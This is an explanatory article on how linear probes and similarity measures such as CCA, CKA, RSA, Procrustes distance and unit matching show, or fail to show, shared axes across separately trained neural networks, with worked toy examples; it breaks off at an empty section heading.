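# What linear probes and similarity measures show about shared axes in independently trained neural networks

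## What it means for two networks to share an axis

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each unit produces a single number in response to the input. Together, these numbers are the layer's representation of the input. They depend on weights that the network learns in training, so it is an open question whether two networks trained separately on the same task end up with the same representation.

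Researchers use many scores to compare networks' representations, and they often treat a high score as evidence that the networks converged on the same internal axes. This inference is sometimes correct, depending first on what "the same axes" means and then on which differences the score ignores. The phrase "the same axes" covers several claims, some much stronger than others.

### Activations as a matrix

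To compare networks, researchers first record how every unit in a layer of each network responds to a set of inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde et al., 2023), a survey of comparison methods, defines a layer's *activation matrix* as the N × D matrix of these responses for N inputs and D units. Each row represents one input as a point in a D-dimensional activation space, and each column contains one unit's responses across all the inputs.

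An *axis* is a direction in that space, defined by a fixed weighting of the units. Each unit has a *native axis*, which puts all the weight on that unit, and infinitely many other axes mix units. A *subspace* is the flat region that a few axes span, such as a plane in a thousand-dimensional space. Two networks can span the same subspace with different axes. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) imagine one network that spans a subspace of human faces with six units and another that spans it with five, so one of the six has no counterpart in the other network.

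Three toy networks, each with two units and four inputs, illustrate the distinctions. Network B is network A rotated by 45 degrees. Network C has the same second unit as A, but its first unit responds ten times as strongly as A's.

| Input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) | (−10, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0, −1) |

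In practice, researchers compare networks that they trained independently, with no learned weights in common. The networks may differ only in the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples, or also in architecture or data. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested the effect of sharing weights by copying the first few blocks of one image network into a second, freezing them, and training the rest of the second from scratch. Sharing just two blocks made the units of the two networks correlate much more closely. Matching axes in two models derived from the same trained model are therefore weak evidence that training in general leads to those axes.

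### Why columns do not line up

The order of units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. Column 1 of one matrix therefore need not correspond to column 1 of the other.

Rotations are a deeper problem because they can change how every unit in a layer responds without changing the network's output for any input. Brown and colleagues use the example of a two-layer network with no nonlinearity, f(x) = W₂W₁x. If we multiply the first layer's output by any rotation O and replace W₂ with W₂O⁻¹, the two changes cancel. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that the weights of a following fully connected layer can compensate for any invertible linear map of the activations, not just a rotation. In a purely linear network, a single unit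 could therefore represent almost anything.

Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately between one set of weights and the next. This is commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the numbers in the table are the values just before a ReLU. After it, A's four rows are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 0), so inputs 3 and 4 have become indistinguishable. B's rows are (0.71, 0.71), (0, 0.71), (0, 0) and (0.71, 0), which are all different. No choice of weights in the next layer can turn either set of rows into the other. Network C does not have this problem, because the next layer only has to divide the first unit's response by ten.

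Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear maps can pass through a nonlinearity, meaning that a map applied before it has an equivalent map after it. With no nonlinearity, every invertible map can. With a ReLU, only reorderings of the units combined with positive rescalings of each one can. With the S-shaped logistic function, only reorderings can. They checked the ReLU case on a small image classifier by transforming one layer, freezing the network up to that point and training the later layers for another 50 epochs. Accuracy recovered far better after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. Brown and colleagues rotated and froze one layer after another, retraining the remaining layers each time. The retrained layers could not undo the rotations, and the damage was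 about as large as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, pass information between layers through a *residual stream*, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that the stream's native axes are special in a trained model, although the architecture does not appear to favor them. Every read and write is a linear map, so one could rotate the stream, adjust the weights to match and keep the same function. The researchers measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If a model stores features in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. In a trained model of 200 million parameters the kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating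 the same activations brought it almost exactly to 3. Models trained with random rotations built into every read and write performed as well as ordinary ones, so good performance does not depend on the native axes being special. The researchers tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each weight.

The axes described so far are special within one network. A second network may not have the same ones, because many different sets of axes might work equally well, each with later layers adapted to it. Brown and colleagues call axes *privileged* if they are special within one network and *convergent* if separate training runs arrive at them. But *privileged axes* now often means native axes that line up across networks more closely than arbitrary rotations of them would.

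### Four grades of agreement

Two matrices that look different can still count as the same representation if a permitted transformation maps one to the other. Researchers have to choose which transformations to permit, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) criticizes much of the work on directions in activation space for not stating that choice. A *shared axis* is therefore an axis in one network that corresponds to an axis in another under a stated class of maps, and the class determines how strong a claim it is to call the axis shared. Researchers usually mean one of four grades of agreement.

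The least demanding condition is that two networks hold **the same decodable information**. Under the strict definition in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) and I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) are both zero for an input X and representations Z₁ and Z₂, so neither representation contains information about the input that the other lacks. A, B and C all meet this condition, as would any network that sent the four inputs to four different points, however scrambled. Any property that can be recovered from one network can then be recovered from the other by some decoder, possibly a very complicated one, but the property need not vary along an axis in either network. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regression trained to read a labelled property from activations. If probes for grammatical number succeed in two networks, each network has some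 axis along which number varies, but the probes don't show whether the two axes correspond in any other way.

The next kind of agreement is **up to a linear map**, where one activation matrix equals the other times an invertible matrix M, plus perhaps a constant shift: Y = XM + b. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, call a version of this "weak alignment". Any property that a linear probe can read from one network, a linear probe can then also read from the other. M gives each axis a counterpart in the other network, but the counterpart depends on how the axis is used. For example, a probe on A that adds the two units has weights (1, 1), and it needs weights (0.1, 1) to give the same readings on C. But if (1, 1) is a *steering direction*, a vector that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, it becomes (10, 1) in C. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis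 Needs a Group Action* finds a related problem in a well-known study of how language models refuse requests. The study used one vector in two interventions and reported both as evidence for a single "refusal direction", although the two uses require different notions of equivalence.

An exact linear map can also exist between the activations of unrelated networks. Kornblith and colleagues prove that when a layer has at least as many units as there are input examples, a measure unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between full-rank activation matrices, because some such map always converts one into the other. In that case, a linear match is informative only if the map also works on inputs not used to fit it.

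A stricter standard is **the same geometry up to rotation**, usually also allowing reflections and a uniform change of scale. These maps preserve angles and the relative distances between inputs, so the same inputs are near or far from each other in both networks and form the same clusters. A and B match perfectly by this standard. A and C do not, because in A input 1 is as far from input 3 as input 2 is from input 4, while in C the first distance is ten times the second. Kornblith and colleagues hold that this is the right standard for neural networks. Training by gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. An arbitrary linear map can erase that similarity, which a rotation preserves. A pure rotation also transforms probes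 and steering directions in the same way, which removes the ambiguity about the vector (1, 1).

Geometry alone does not distinguish one set of perpendicular axes from another. The last grade requires **the same individual axes up to order and scale**, so that each unit in one network has a partner in the other with the same profile of responses, apart from a constant factor. A and C meet this requirement, but B does not, because its first unit is an equal mixture of A's two and responds to all four inputs, while each of A's units responds to two. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) describes two competing hypotheses. Under the "arbitrary basis hypothesis", networks converge on similar subspaces with arbitrarily rotated axes, while under the "convergent basis hypothesis", they converge on similar tuning of the units themselves.

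Only this last grade justifies transferring a finding about a single unit from one network to another. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) explain that if a network's native axes are arbitrary, analyzing single units reveals no more than analyzing random directions, whereas if the axes are privileged, methods whose results don't change under rotation miss real structure. To tell the two cases apart, they rotate one network's axes at random, which preserves every distance, and check whether its units now match the other network's units less well. They also treat convergence and content as separate questions, because an axis may recur across many networks without corresponding to anything a person could name, and another may track sentiment perfectly in one network but appear in no other.

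The four grades do not fall in a simple order. Rescaling single units, as in C, keeps the individual axes but changes the geometry, while rotating them, as in B, keeps the geometry but changes the axes. Kornblith and colleagues note that any measure that ignores both rotations and the rescaling of individual units must ignore every invertible linear map, because every such map breaks down into a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation. Anyone comparing networks therefore has to choose which of these differences to count.

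### How the question arose

The idea of comparing distances instead of coordinates came partly from a dispute in philosophy. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had argued that nobody could say whether two networks had the same space of meanings without first establishing that the dimensions were the same. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the dimensions need not match if the points are the same distances apart, and they correlated those distances across small networks trained to sort colours. Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2008) introduced a similar method to neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), because there was no known pairing between the units of a model and the channels of a brain recording. Li and colleagues (2015) returned to comparing units. They trained four image networks that differed only in their random starting weights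 and reached nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then asked whether reordering one network's units would align it with another and, if not, whether one network's space was a rotated version of the other's. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that increasingly capable models, including models of images and models of text, are converging on a shared representation of reality. They defined alignment through the similarities between pairs of inputs, so their hypothesis concerns geometry and makes no claim about individual axes. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, call this notion of convergence underspecified.

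### Kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence consists of mathematical proofs that certain networks must agree, or that they need not. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses deep linear networks whose weights can drift continuously, changing the hidden representation while the output stays fixed. By contrast, Yamins and Nayebi prove that under strict conditions on the task and the size of the networks, linear agreement at two adjacent layers implies agreement on individual axes. These results are guaranteed only under their assumptions, which trained networks may not meet.

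Simulations provide a *chance baseline*, the score that a measure gives to unrelated representations. A score of 0.6 means little without knowing whether random numbers would have scored 0.1 or 0.55. Researchers can also test a measure on cases where they already know the answer. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) does this by checking how well various measures distinguish between known families of vision models.

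Direct comparisons of trained networks are the most common evidence and the hardest to interpret alone, because the same similarity score can reflect shared axes, shared geometry or a very flexible map. In transfer experiments, researchers take a probe, a steering direction or a whole block of layers from one network, insert it into another through a connecting map, and test whether it still works. What success shows again depends on the map. If the map can only reorder and rescale units, success is evidence of shared native axes, but a transfer that allows any linear map can work even if the two networks' individual units have nothing in common.

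## How the measures work and which differences they ignore

The formula of every similarity measure determines which maps between representations are permitted. Linear regression fits such a map explicitly. Other measures fit no map and instead compare quantities that certain maps cannot change, such as the distances between inputs' representations. Both kinds of measure have *invariances*, which are changes to a representation that do not affect the score, so even a perfect score shows agreement only up to those changes.

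In the formulas below, X and Y are two layers' activation matrices for the same n inputs, with each column's mean subtracted. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖X‖² is the sum of X's squared entries, which is proportional to the layer's total variance. The toy networks' columns already average zero. B is A rotated by 45 degrees, and C is A with its first unit multiplied by ten. A fourth network, D, shows failures that the other three do not. It has the same first unit as C, but its second unit responds to the four inputs with 0.71, −0.71, 0.71 and −0.71. Inputs 2 and 4 therefore produce the same response in D, (0, −0.71), so no later layer can respond to them differently.

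### Linear predictivity and linear probes

The most direct way to find out whether two layers agree up to a linear map is to fit the map. To compute *linear predictivity*, researchers split the inputs into a training set and a test set. On the training inputs they find the weight matrix W that minimizes

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The solution is W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. The term λ‖W‖² is the *ridge penalty*, which discourages large weights, and setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares. They then apply W to the test inputs and compute the share of Y's variance that it predicts:

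R² = 1 − ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖²

For A and C, inputs 1 and 2 are enough to fit the map exactly. It multiplies the first unit by ten and leaves the second unchanged, and it predicts inputs 3 and 4 without error, so R² is 1. For A and B, the fitted map is a rotation, and it also predicts inputs 3 and 4 exactly. Procedures vary in practice. *Soft Matching Distance*, for example, used 70% of the inputs for fitting, 10% for choosing among eight values of λ and 20% for testing. Its score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, averaged over the channels of a brain recording.

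The R² of a linear regression depends on which network is the predictor. Suppose a network has a single unit, identical to A's first. A predicts that network perfectly, but the single unit predicts only half of A's variance, so R² is 1 in one direction and 0.5 in the other. Although A and C are linear maps of each other, the same unit predicts 99% of C's variance, because C's first unit has a variance of 200 out of a total of 202. Averaging R² over the target's units instead of pooling their variance would give 0.5 for C as well. Kornblith and colleagues state the general rule that applying an invertible linear map to the predictor leaves pooled, unpenalized R² unchanged, but applying one to the target can change it.

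The ridge penalty also removes part of that freedom for the predictor. With λ = 2 and no test split, A predicts C with an R² of 0.75, while C predicts A with an R² of 0.875. C's first unit is so large that a weight of about 0.1 recovers A's first unit, and the penalty on such a small weight is negligible. The penalty alone can therefore push a ridge score below 1, even when an exact linear map exists.

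A *linear probe* is the same calculation with a column of labels in place of Y. For a yes-or-no property, the probe adds up the units' responses with fitted weights and applies a threshold, and researchers measure its accuracy on held-out inputs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, analysed the use of this tool on brain recordings, and their cautions also apply to neural networks. A decoder that tells one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog shows only that the two pictures evoke different responses, which is already true in the retina. To show that the two categories are linearly separable, it has to work on pictures of cats and dogs that were not in the training set. Even then, the representation might separate them by the shape of the ears or eyes.

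The fitted weights are even harder to interpret. Suppose unit 1 carries a signal plus some noise, and unit 2 carries the same noise and nothing else. The best probe subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, so it points along (1, −1), even though only unit 1 carries the signal. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that when two channels are almost equally informative, the fitting procedure may select one and drop the other. If probes for the same property have quite different weights in two networks, the difference may therefore come from the noise or the penalty rather than from how the networks represent the property.

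### Canonical correlation

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) treats the two layers alike. It finds a weighting w of X's units and a weighting v of Y's units that make Xw and Yv correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the narrower layer has no directions left. Researchers usually summarize the resulting correlations, ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, by the mean of ρ or of ρ².

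The mean of ρ² also equals ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / p, where p is the number of units in the narrower layer. Q_X is a matrix of perpendicular, unit-length columns that span the same space as X's columns, and Q_Y is the equivalent for Y. Replacing X and Y with these matrices discards the size of each direction and the angles between the original axes, so any invertible linear map of either layer leaves the score unchanged. A scores 1 with both B and C. C and D have canonical correlations of 1 and 0 because they share one direction but not the other, so their mean ρ² is 0.5.

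CCA has a weakness: it counts a direction with almost no variance as much as the largest one. When a layer's directions differ greatly in variance, small perturbations of the data can change the result, as both Kornblith and colleagues and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) point out. To address this, singular vector CCA (SVCCA) discards the smallest principal components before running CCA. A common rule is to keep enough components to explain 99% of the variance. This rule removes the second unit of both C and D, so SVCCA gives the two networks a score of 1.

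Projection-weighted CCA takes a weighted average of all the correlations, but the weights have been defined in two ways. Kornblith and colleagues weight each canonical direction by the sum of its absolute overlaps with the individual units, so rotating the layer changes the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) follows the method's reference code and sums the direction's absolute values over the inputs. Rotation has no effect on this sum because it does not involve the individual units.

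### Similarity matrices: RSA and CKA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two networks without relating one network's units to the other's. For each network, researchers compute the distance between its representations of every pair of inputs. With n inputs, this gives a matrix with n(n − 1)/2 distances above the diagonal. They then correlate one network's distances with the other's. The result depends on which distance measure and type of correlation they choose.

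Take Euclidean distance and Spearman correlation, which replaces values by their ranks and gives tied values their average rank. The four inputs make six pairs:

| Pair of inputs | Distance in A | Distance in C | Rank in A | Rank in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 1–4, 2–3, 3–4 (each) | 1.41 | 10.05 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1–3 | 2 | 20 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 2–4 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 1 |

The average rank is 3.5. The correlation is proportional to a sum in which each pair contributes the product of its two deviations from that average. The four tied pairs contribute nothing, because their rank in C is exactly average. Pair 1–3 contributes 2 × 2.5 = 5 and pair 2–4 contributes 2 × (−2.5) = −5, so the sum and the RSA score are both zero. Correlating the raw distances instead of the ranks gives 0.09. A and B have identical distances, so they score 1 with either ranks or raw distances.

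Using cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two response vectors, changes the result for A and C. Stretching the first unit tenfold happens to preserve all the angles among these four inputs, so the two lists of distances are identical and RSA gives 1. Klabunde and colleagues note that RSA ignores any transformation that leaves the similarity matrix unchanged, and which transformations do so depends on the function used to fill the matrix. Correlation distance, another common choice, is sensitive even to rotations, because it subtracts each input's average response across units before comparing, and that average depends on the native axes. In B, input 1 evokes 0.71 on both units, so subtracting the average leaves only zeros and the correlation is undefined, although it is defined for the same input in A.

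*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) fills the matrix with dot products. The matrix XXᵀ holds the dot product between the responses to every pair of inputs. Linear CKA multiplies the two networks' matrices entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the size of each matrix. Kornblith and colleagues show that the same number comes from comparing units instead of inputs:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

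The second form is easier to calculate for these networks. AᵀA has 2 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its size is √8. CᵀC has 200 and 2 on its diagonal, so its size is √40,004, or almost exactly 200. AᵀC has 20 and 2 on its diagonal, and their squares add up to 404. The score for A and C is therefore 404 / (2.83 × 200) = 0.71. Every entry of AᵀB is 1.41 or −1.41, so the four squares add up to 8 and the score for A and B is 8 / (√8 × √8) = 1.

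Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a different function of two response vectors, called a *kernel*. The usual alternative, the radial basis function, decays with the distance between the vectors at a rate the researcher sets. If it decays quickly, CKA depends mostly on which inputs are close together. Kornblith and colleagues found that the radial basis function and the dot product gave similar results in most of their experiments. Ordinary CKA is inflated when there are few inputs, and an unbiased estimator corrects for this.

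RSA and CKA are more closely related than their usual scores suggest. *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) showed that the two are largely equivalent once RSA includes a step that subtracts means from the distance matrix. For squared Euclidean distances, this is because subtracting the row and column means turns the distance matrix into −2 times the matrix of dot products. A follow-up, *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025), covers the nonlinear versions too. The gap between 0 and 0.71 for A and C therefore comes from the missing subtraction and the use of ranks, not from the two methods measuring different properties of the networks.

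*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, also lists a cruder measure, the size of the difference between the two networks' similarity matrices. If the matrices contain dot products and nothing is normalized, doubling all of one network's activations changes the result.

### Procrustes distance and matching of single units

*Procrustes distance* does search for an alignment, but only among rotations and reflections. If O(N) denotes all of these in N dimensions, the distance is

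d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all Q in O(N)

Researchers usually first rescale both matrices to ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, so that overall size does not affect the distance. The squared distance can be computed without a search, as ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. This second formula also works for layers of different widths. After rescaling, the distance runs from 0 to √2. It is 0 for A and B. The singular values of AᵀC are 20 and 2, and rescaling divides their sum by 2 × 14.2. The distance between A and C is therefore √(2 − 2 × 0.774) = 0.67.

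Restricting Q to reorderings gives a measure of agreement between single units. *Soft Matching Distance* calls this the one-to-one matching distance. Although N units have N! possible orderings, standard algorithms for assignment problems find the best one quickly. When the layers have different widths, no one-to-one pairing exists, and *soft matching* allows fractional pairs. Each of X's N_x units has 1/N_x of a unit of weight to give away, each of Y's N_y units must receive 1/N_y, and the score is the largest achievable value of

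Σ P_ij corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where P_ij is the weight passing from X's unit i to Y's unit j. For layers of equal width, this is the average correlation between units after the best one-to-one pairing. Correlation ignores a positive rescaling of either unit, so A and C score 1. The correlations between A's units and B's are 0.71 in three cases and −0.71 in the fourth. The best pairing avoids the negative one and averages 0.71. Pairing the units the other way gives 0.

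Soft matching limits how much each unit may receive. A simpler method, *semi-matching*, has no such limit and pairs every unit in X with the unit in Y that correlates with it best, even if that unit has already been used. This tends to make a wide layer look similar to everything. *Soft Matching Distance* gives an example with two unrelated three-unit networks and a six-unit network. Semi-matching gives each small network a perfect score with the large one and a score of 0 with the other small one, while soft matching rates the large network as 50% correlated with each small one.

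A and B have a soft matching score of 0.71 even though they have no unit in common, because the score averages the correlations between matched units, and a 45-degree rotation in two dimensions leaves every unit partly correlated with a unit in the other network. Yamins and Nayebi use a stricter measure in their proofs, the fraction of one network's axes that map exactly onto single axes of the other, up to a scale factor. On that measure, A and C score 1, and A and B score 0. Exact matches are rare in trained networks, so the informative comparison is between the soft matching score in native axes and the score after a random rotation.

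### Mutual nearest neighbours

*Mutual nearest neighbours* measures only local geometry. For each input, it counts how many of the k closest inputs in X are also among the k closest in Y, then divides by k. The score is the average over all inputs. Gröger and colleagues point out that the score stays the same under any transformation that preserves the sets of neighbours, even one that bends the space or moves distant clusters further apart.

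With k = 2, each input has the same two nearest neighbours in A and B. In A, the neighbours of input 2 are inputs 1 and 3. In C, the closest neighbour of input 2 is input 4, at a distance of 2, and inputs 1 and 3 tie for the remaining place. Input 2 therefore keeps only one of its neighbours from A. Input 4 also keeps one, while inputs 1 and 3 keep both, so A and C score (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75. With so few inputs, unrelated networks would average 0.67. C and D score 1 if the computer breaks ties the same way in both.

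### The measures side by side

The table below compares each measure with the four grades of agreement. "Yes" means the change named in the column heading never affects the score. The entries follow from the formulas above.

| Measure | Any one-to-one recoding (same information) | Any invertible linear map | Rotation and uniform scaling (same geometry) | Reordering and rescaling of units (same axes) |
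|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, pooled R² | No | Predictor only | Yes | Predictor yes, target reordering only |
| Ridge regression, fixed λ | No | No | Rotation yes, scaling of target only | Reordering only |
| Linear probe, no penalty | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean canonical correlation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | No | If the same subspace survives | Yes | If the same subspace survives |
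| RSA, Euclidean distance | No | No | Yes | Reordering only |
| RSA, correlation distance | No | No | Scaling only | Reordering only |
| Linear CKA | No | No | Yes | Reordering only |
| Procrustes distance, rescaled | No | No | Yes | Reordering only |
| Soft matching correlation | No | No | Scaling only | Yes |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | No | No | Yes | Reordering only |

None of these measures tests whether two representations contain strictly the same decodable information. Mutual information would ignore every one-to-one recoding, but Kornblith and colleagues consider it useless for comparing representations. If every layer of a network is invertible, each layer contains all the information about the input, so any two layers share the same amount of information however different they are.

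The scores of the toy networks are:

| Measure | A and B | A and C | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, pooled R² | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Spearman | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| RSA, cosine distance, Spearman | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.71 | 0.9999 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Soft matching correlation | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |
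| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Like the four grades of agreement, the measures do not form a single scale from lenient to strict. A and C pass unit matching but fail CKA, while A and B pass CKA but fail unit matching. Regression is more lenient than both, in the sense that a perfect score on linear CKA or unit matching guarantees an exact linear map. But that ordering holds only for perfect scores. CKA gives C and D a score of 0.9999, far higher than its score for A and C, even though A and C differ only in the size of one unit and D has lost a distinction that C makes. Spearman RSA on Euclidean distances gives C and D a perfect score, so even a perfect score on this measure does not guarantee that two networks hold the same information.

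A low score on one measure is therefore no reason to distrust a high score on another. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares sets of six emotion directions derived from different collections of stimuli. It reports linear CKA, RSA and the plain cosine between matching directions, and notes that two sets can agree on one measure without agreeing on the others. The cosine compares coordinates directly, so it ignores almost no differences and makes sense only where both sets of directions use the same coordinates.

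### Similarity as agreement between linear readouts

The formulas above describe geometry, but some of them also have a meaning in terms of what a linear decoder can extract. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, start from a single decoding task, defined by a target z with one number per input. For each network they find the weights w that make the readout Xw agree with z as well as possible, subject to a penalty. The solution is

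w = G(X)⁻¹Xᵀz / n, with G(X) = aXᵀX/n + bI

Here a sets the penalty on large outputs and b the penalty on large weights. Setting a = 1 and b = λ gives ridge regression. The same method gives weights v for the other network. The agreement between the two networks on this task is the dot product of their readouts, Xw and Yv.

They then average over many tasks, with target values that are uncorrelated between inputs and have equal variance. The average agreement is the overlap between two similarity matrices, one per network, whose form depends on a and b. Dividing this by the average agreement of each network with itself gives familiar measures. Penalizing only the weights (a = 0) gives exactly linear CKA, and penalizing only the output (a = 1, b = 0) gives the mean squared canonical correlation for layers of equal width. Intermediate values of a and b give measures between these two. *Generalized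 Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) had already proposed such a family, with a single parameter that moves from CCA to CKA.

A and C show how the two penalties differ. One task separates input 1 from input 3, with z = (1, 0, −1, 0), and another separates input 2 from input 4, with z = (0, 1, 0, −1). Under CKA's penalty with b = 1, A's readouts are half of z on both tasks, while C's are 50 times z on the first and half of z on the second. Every readout has the right pattern, but C's are a hundred times larger on the first task than on the second, while A's are the same size on both. This mismatch lowers CKA to 0.71. CCA's penalty includes the size of the output, so both networks produce z itself on both tasks, and the score is 1.

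Procrustes distance has a looser connection to readouts. Harvey and colleagues prove that it bounds the average squared distance between them from both sides:

P⁴ / R ≤ average of ‖Xw − Yv‖² ≤ (2(α + β)P² − P⁴) / R

P is the Procrustes distance between the two layers after a normalization that depends on the penalty. α and β are the sums of the diagonals of the two similarity matrices, and R is roughly the number of dimensions over which those matrices differ. If the Procrustes distance is small, the readouts must be close on average. Readouts that are close on average imply a small Procrustes distance only if R is also small. If two networks differ slightly in many dimensions, the Procrustes distance can be large even though the readouts are very close on average. For A and C, with α = β = 1, P² is 0.45 and R is 2, its lowest possible value. The bounds are 0.10 and 0.80, and the true average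 is 0.48.

These results show that CKA and CCA measure similarity in the information that can be decoded from two networks. They compare the outputs Xw and Yv, each a list with one number per input, and ignore the directions w and v, which are the axes. For the task that separates input 1 from input 3, the best direction is (1, 0) in A and (0.71, 0.71) in B, and both produce the same readout. A CKA of 1 therefore shows that any linear decoder for A has an equally good counterpart for B. It does not identify that counterpart or give any reason to expect it to use the same units, so finding it requires fitting a map or training a new probe.

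Averaging also makes the scores less informative about any one property. The averages give equal weight to every way of labelling the inputs, including the many labellings a network would never need to compute, which are the majority. For C and D, the average agreement measured by CKA is 0.9999, even though a decoder can separate input 2 from input 4 perfectly in C and not at all in D. Harvey and colleagues mention using fixed sets of meaningful targets as an alternative.

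### Why large directions dominate CKA and RSA

The scores for C and D are so high because the networks agree on their largest direction. Kornblith and colleagues make this precise by splitting each layer into principal components. Let component i of X have variance sᵢ, let component j of Y have variance tⱼ, and let oᵢⱼ be the squared correlation between the two components' patterns over the inputs. Then CCA, regression from X to Y and linear CKA are sums of the same overlaps with different weights:

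- Mean squared canonical correlation = Σ oᵢⱼ / p
- Regression R², with Y as the target = Σ tⱼ oᵢⱼ / Σ tⱼ
- Linear CKA = Σ sᵢ tⱼ oᵢⱼ / √(Σ sᵢ² Σ tⱼ²)

CCA counts every component equally. Regression weights each component by its variance in the target, and CKA weights it by its variance in both networks. C and D each have two components, with variances in the ratio 200 to 2, and share only the larger one. CCA therefore gives a similarity of 0.5, regression gives 200/202, or 0.99, and CKA gives 200²/(200² + 2²), or 0.9999.

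Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived the same pattern for larger matrices. They replaced one principal component of a dataset with noise of equal variance and compared the result with the original. The loss in CKA grows with the square of that component's variance, while the loss in the cosine form of Procrustes distance grows in proportion to the variance. Converting that cosine into an angle makes the score even more sensitive when two datasets nearly match. On the paper's angular version, where 1 is a perfect match, C and D score 0.91. The derivation closely matched the scores they computed on five sets of recordings from monkeys.

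They also tested what a high score guarantees. Starting from random noise, they adjusted an artificial dataset step by step until its similarity to a recording was close to 1, checking along the way which properties of the task a linear decoder could recover from it. When they maximized CKA, the artificial data captured the recording's largest component early and the smaller ones only at very high scores. In one recording, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. CKA approached 1 even though the artificial data never encoded which of the two was relevant as well as the recording did. Cross-validated ridge regression could fail in a similar way. When they optimized CKA and Procrustes similarity together, a high Procrustes score always came with a high CKA, but CKA could be high without a high Procrustes score. Harvey and colleagues later stated this one-sided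 relation as a theorem.

RSA has the same bias, because a Euclidean distance sums squared differences over all directions, and directions with small differences barely affect the order of the distances. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) measured how often RSA detects a single meaningful dimension tested against a full similarity matrix. Broad, high-variance dimensions such as "animal-related" were easy to detect. Detection fell sharply for low-variance dimensions, which captured finer properties such as being fluffy or orange. Splitting the similarity matrix into separate dimensions before testing kept the detection rate high for both kinds.

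Kornblith and colleagues consider the weighting an advantage because the large components are the ones that recur across training runs. They also found that two image classifiers trained on ten categories had 64 units in the next-to-last layer, but their similarity matrices acted alike on only about ten dimensions. Whether that is enough agreement depends on the purpose. A probe or steering direction for a rare property may lie in a part of the space that contributes almost nothing to CKA, in which case a high score is not evidence that the other network has a matching axis.

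One alternative is to report agreement separately for components of different sizes. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, did this for brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. They used a set of training images to rotate one person's responses onto another's. On held-out images, they divided the variance that the two people shared at each rank by the variance within each person. The shared structure extended over about two orders of magnitude in rank, and much of it was in dimensions with too little variance to affect an ordinary score. A conventional RSA on the same kind of data was sensitive to only a handful of dimensions, so it could not distinguish representations that agreed on only those from representations that agreed on many more.

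## Theory of when separately trained networks must agree

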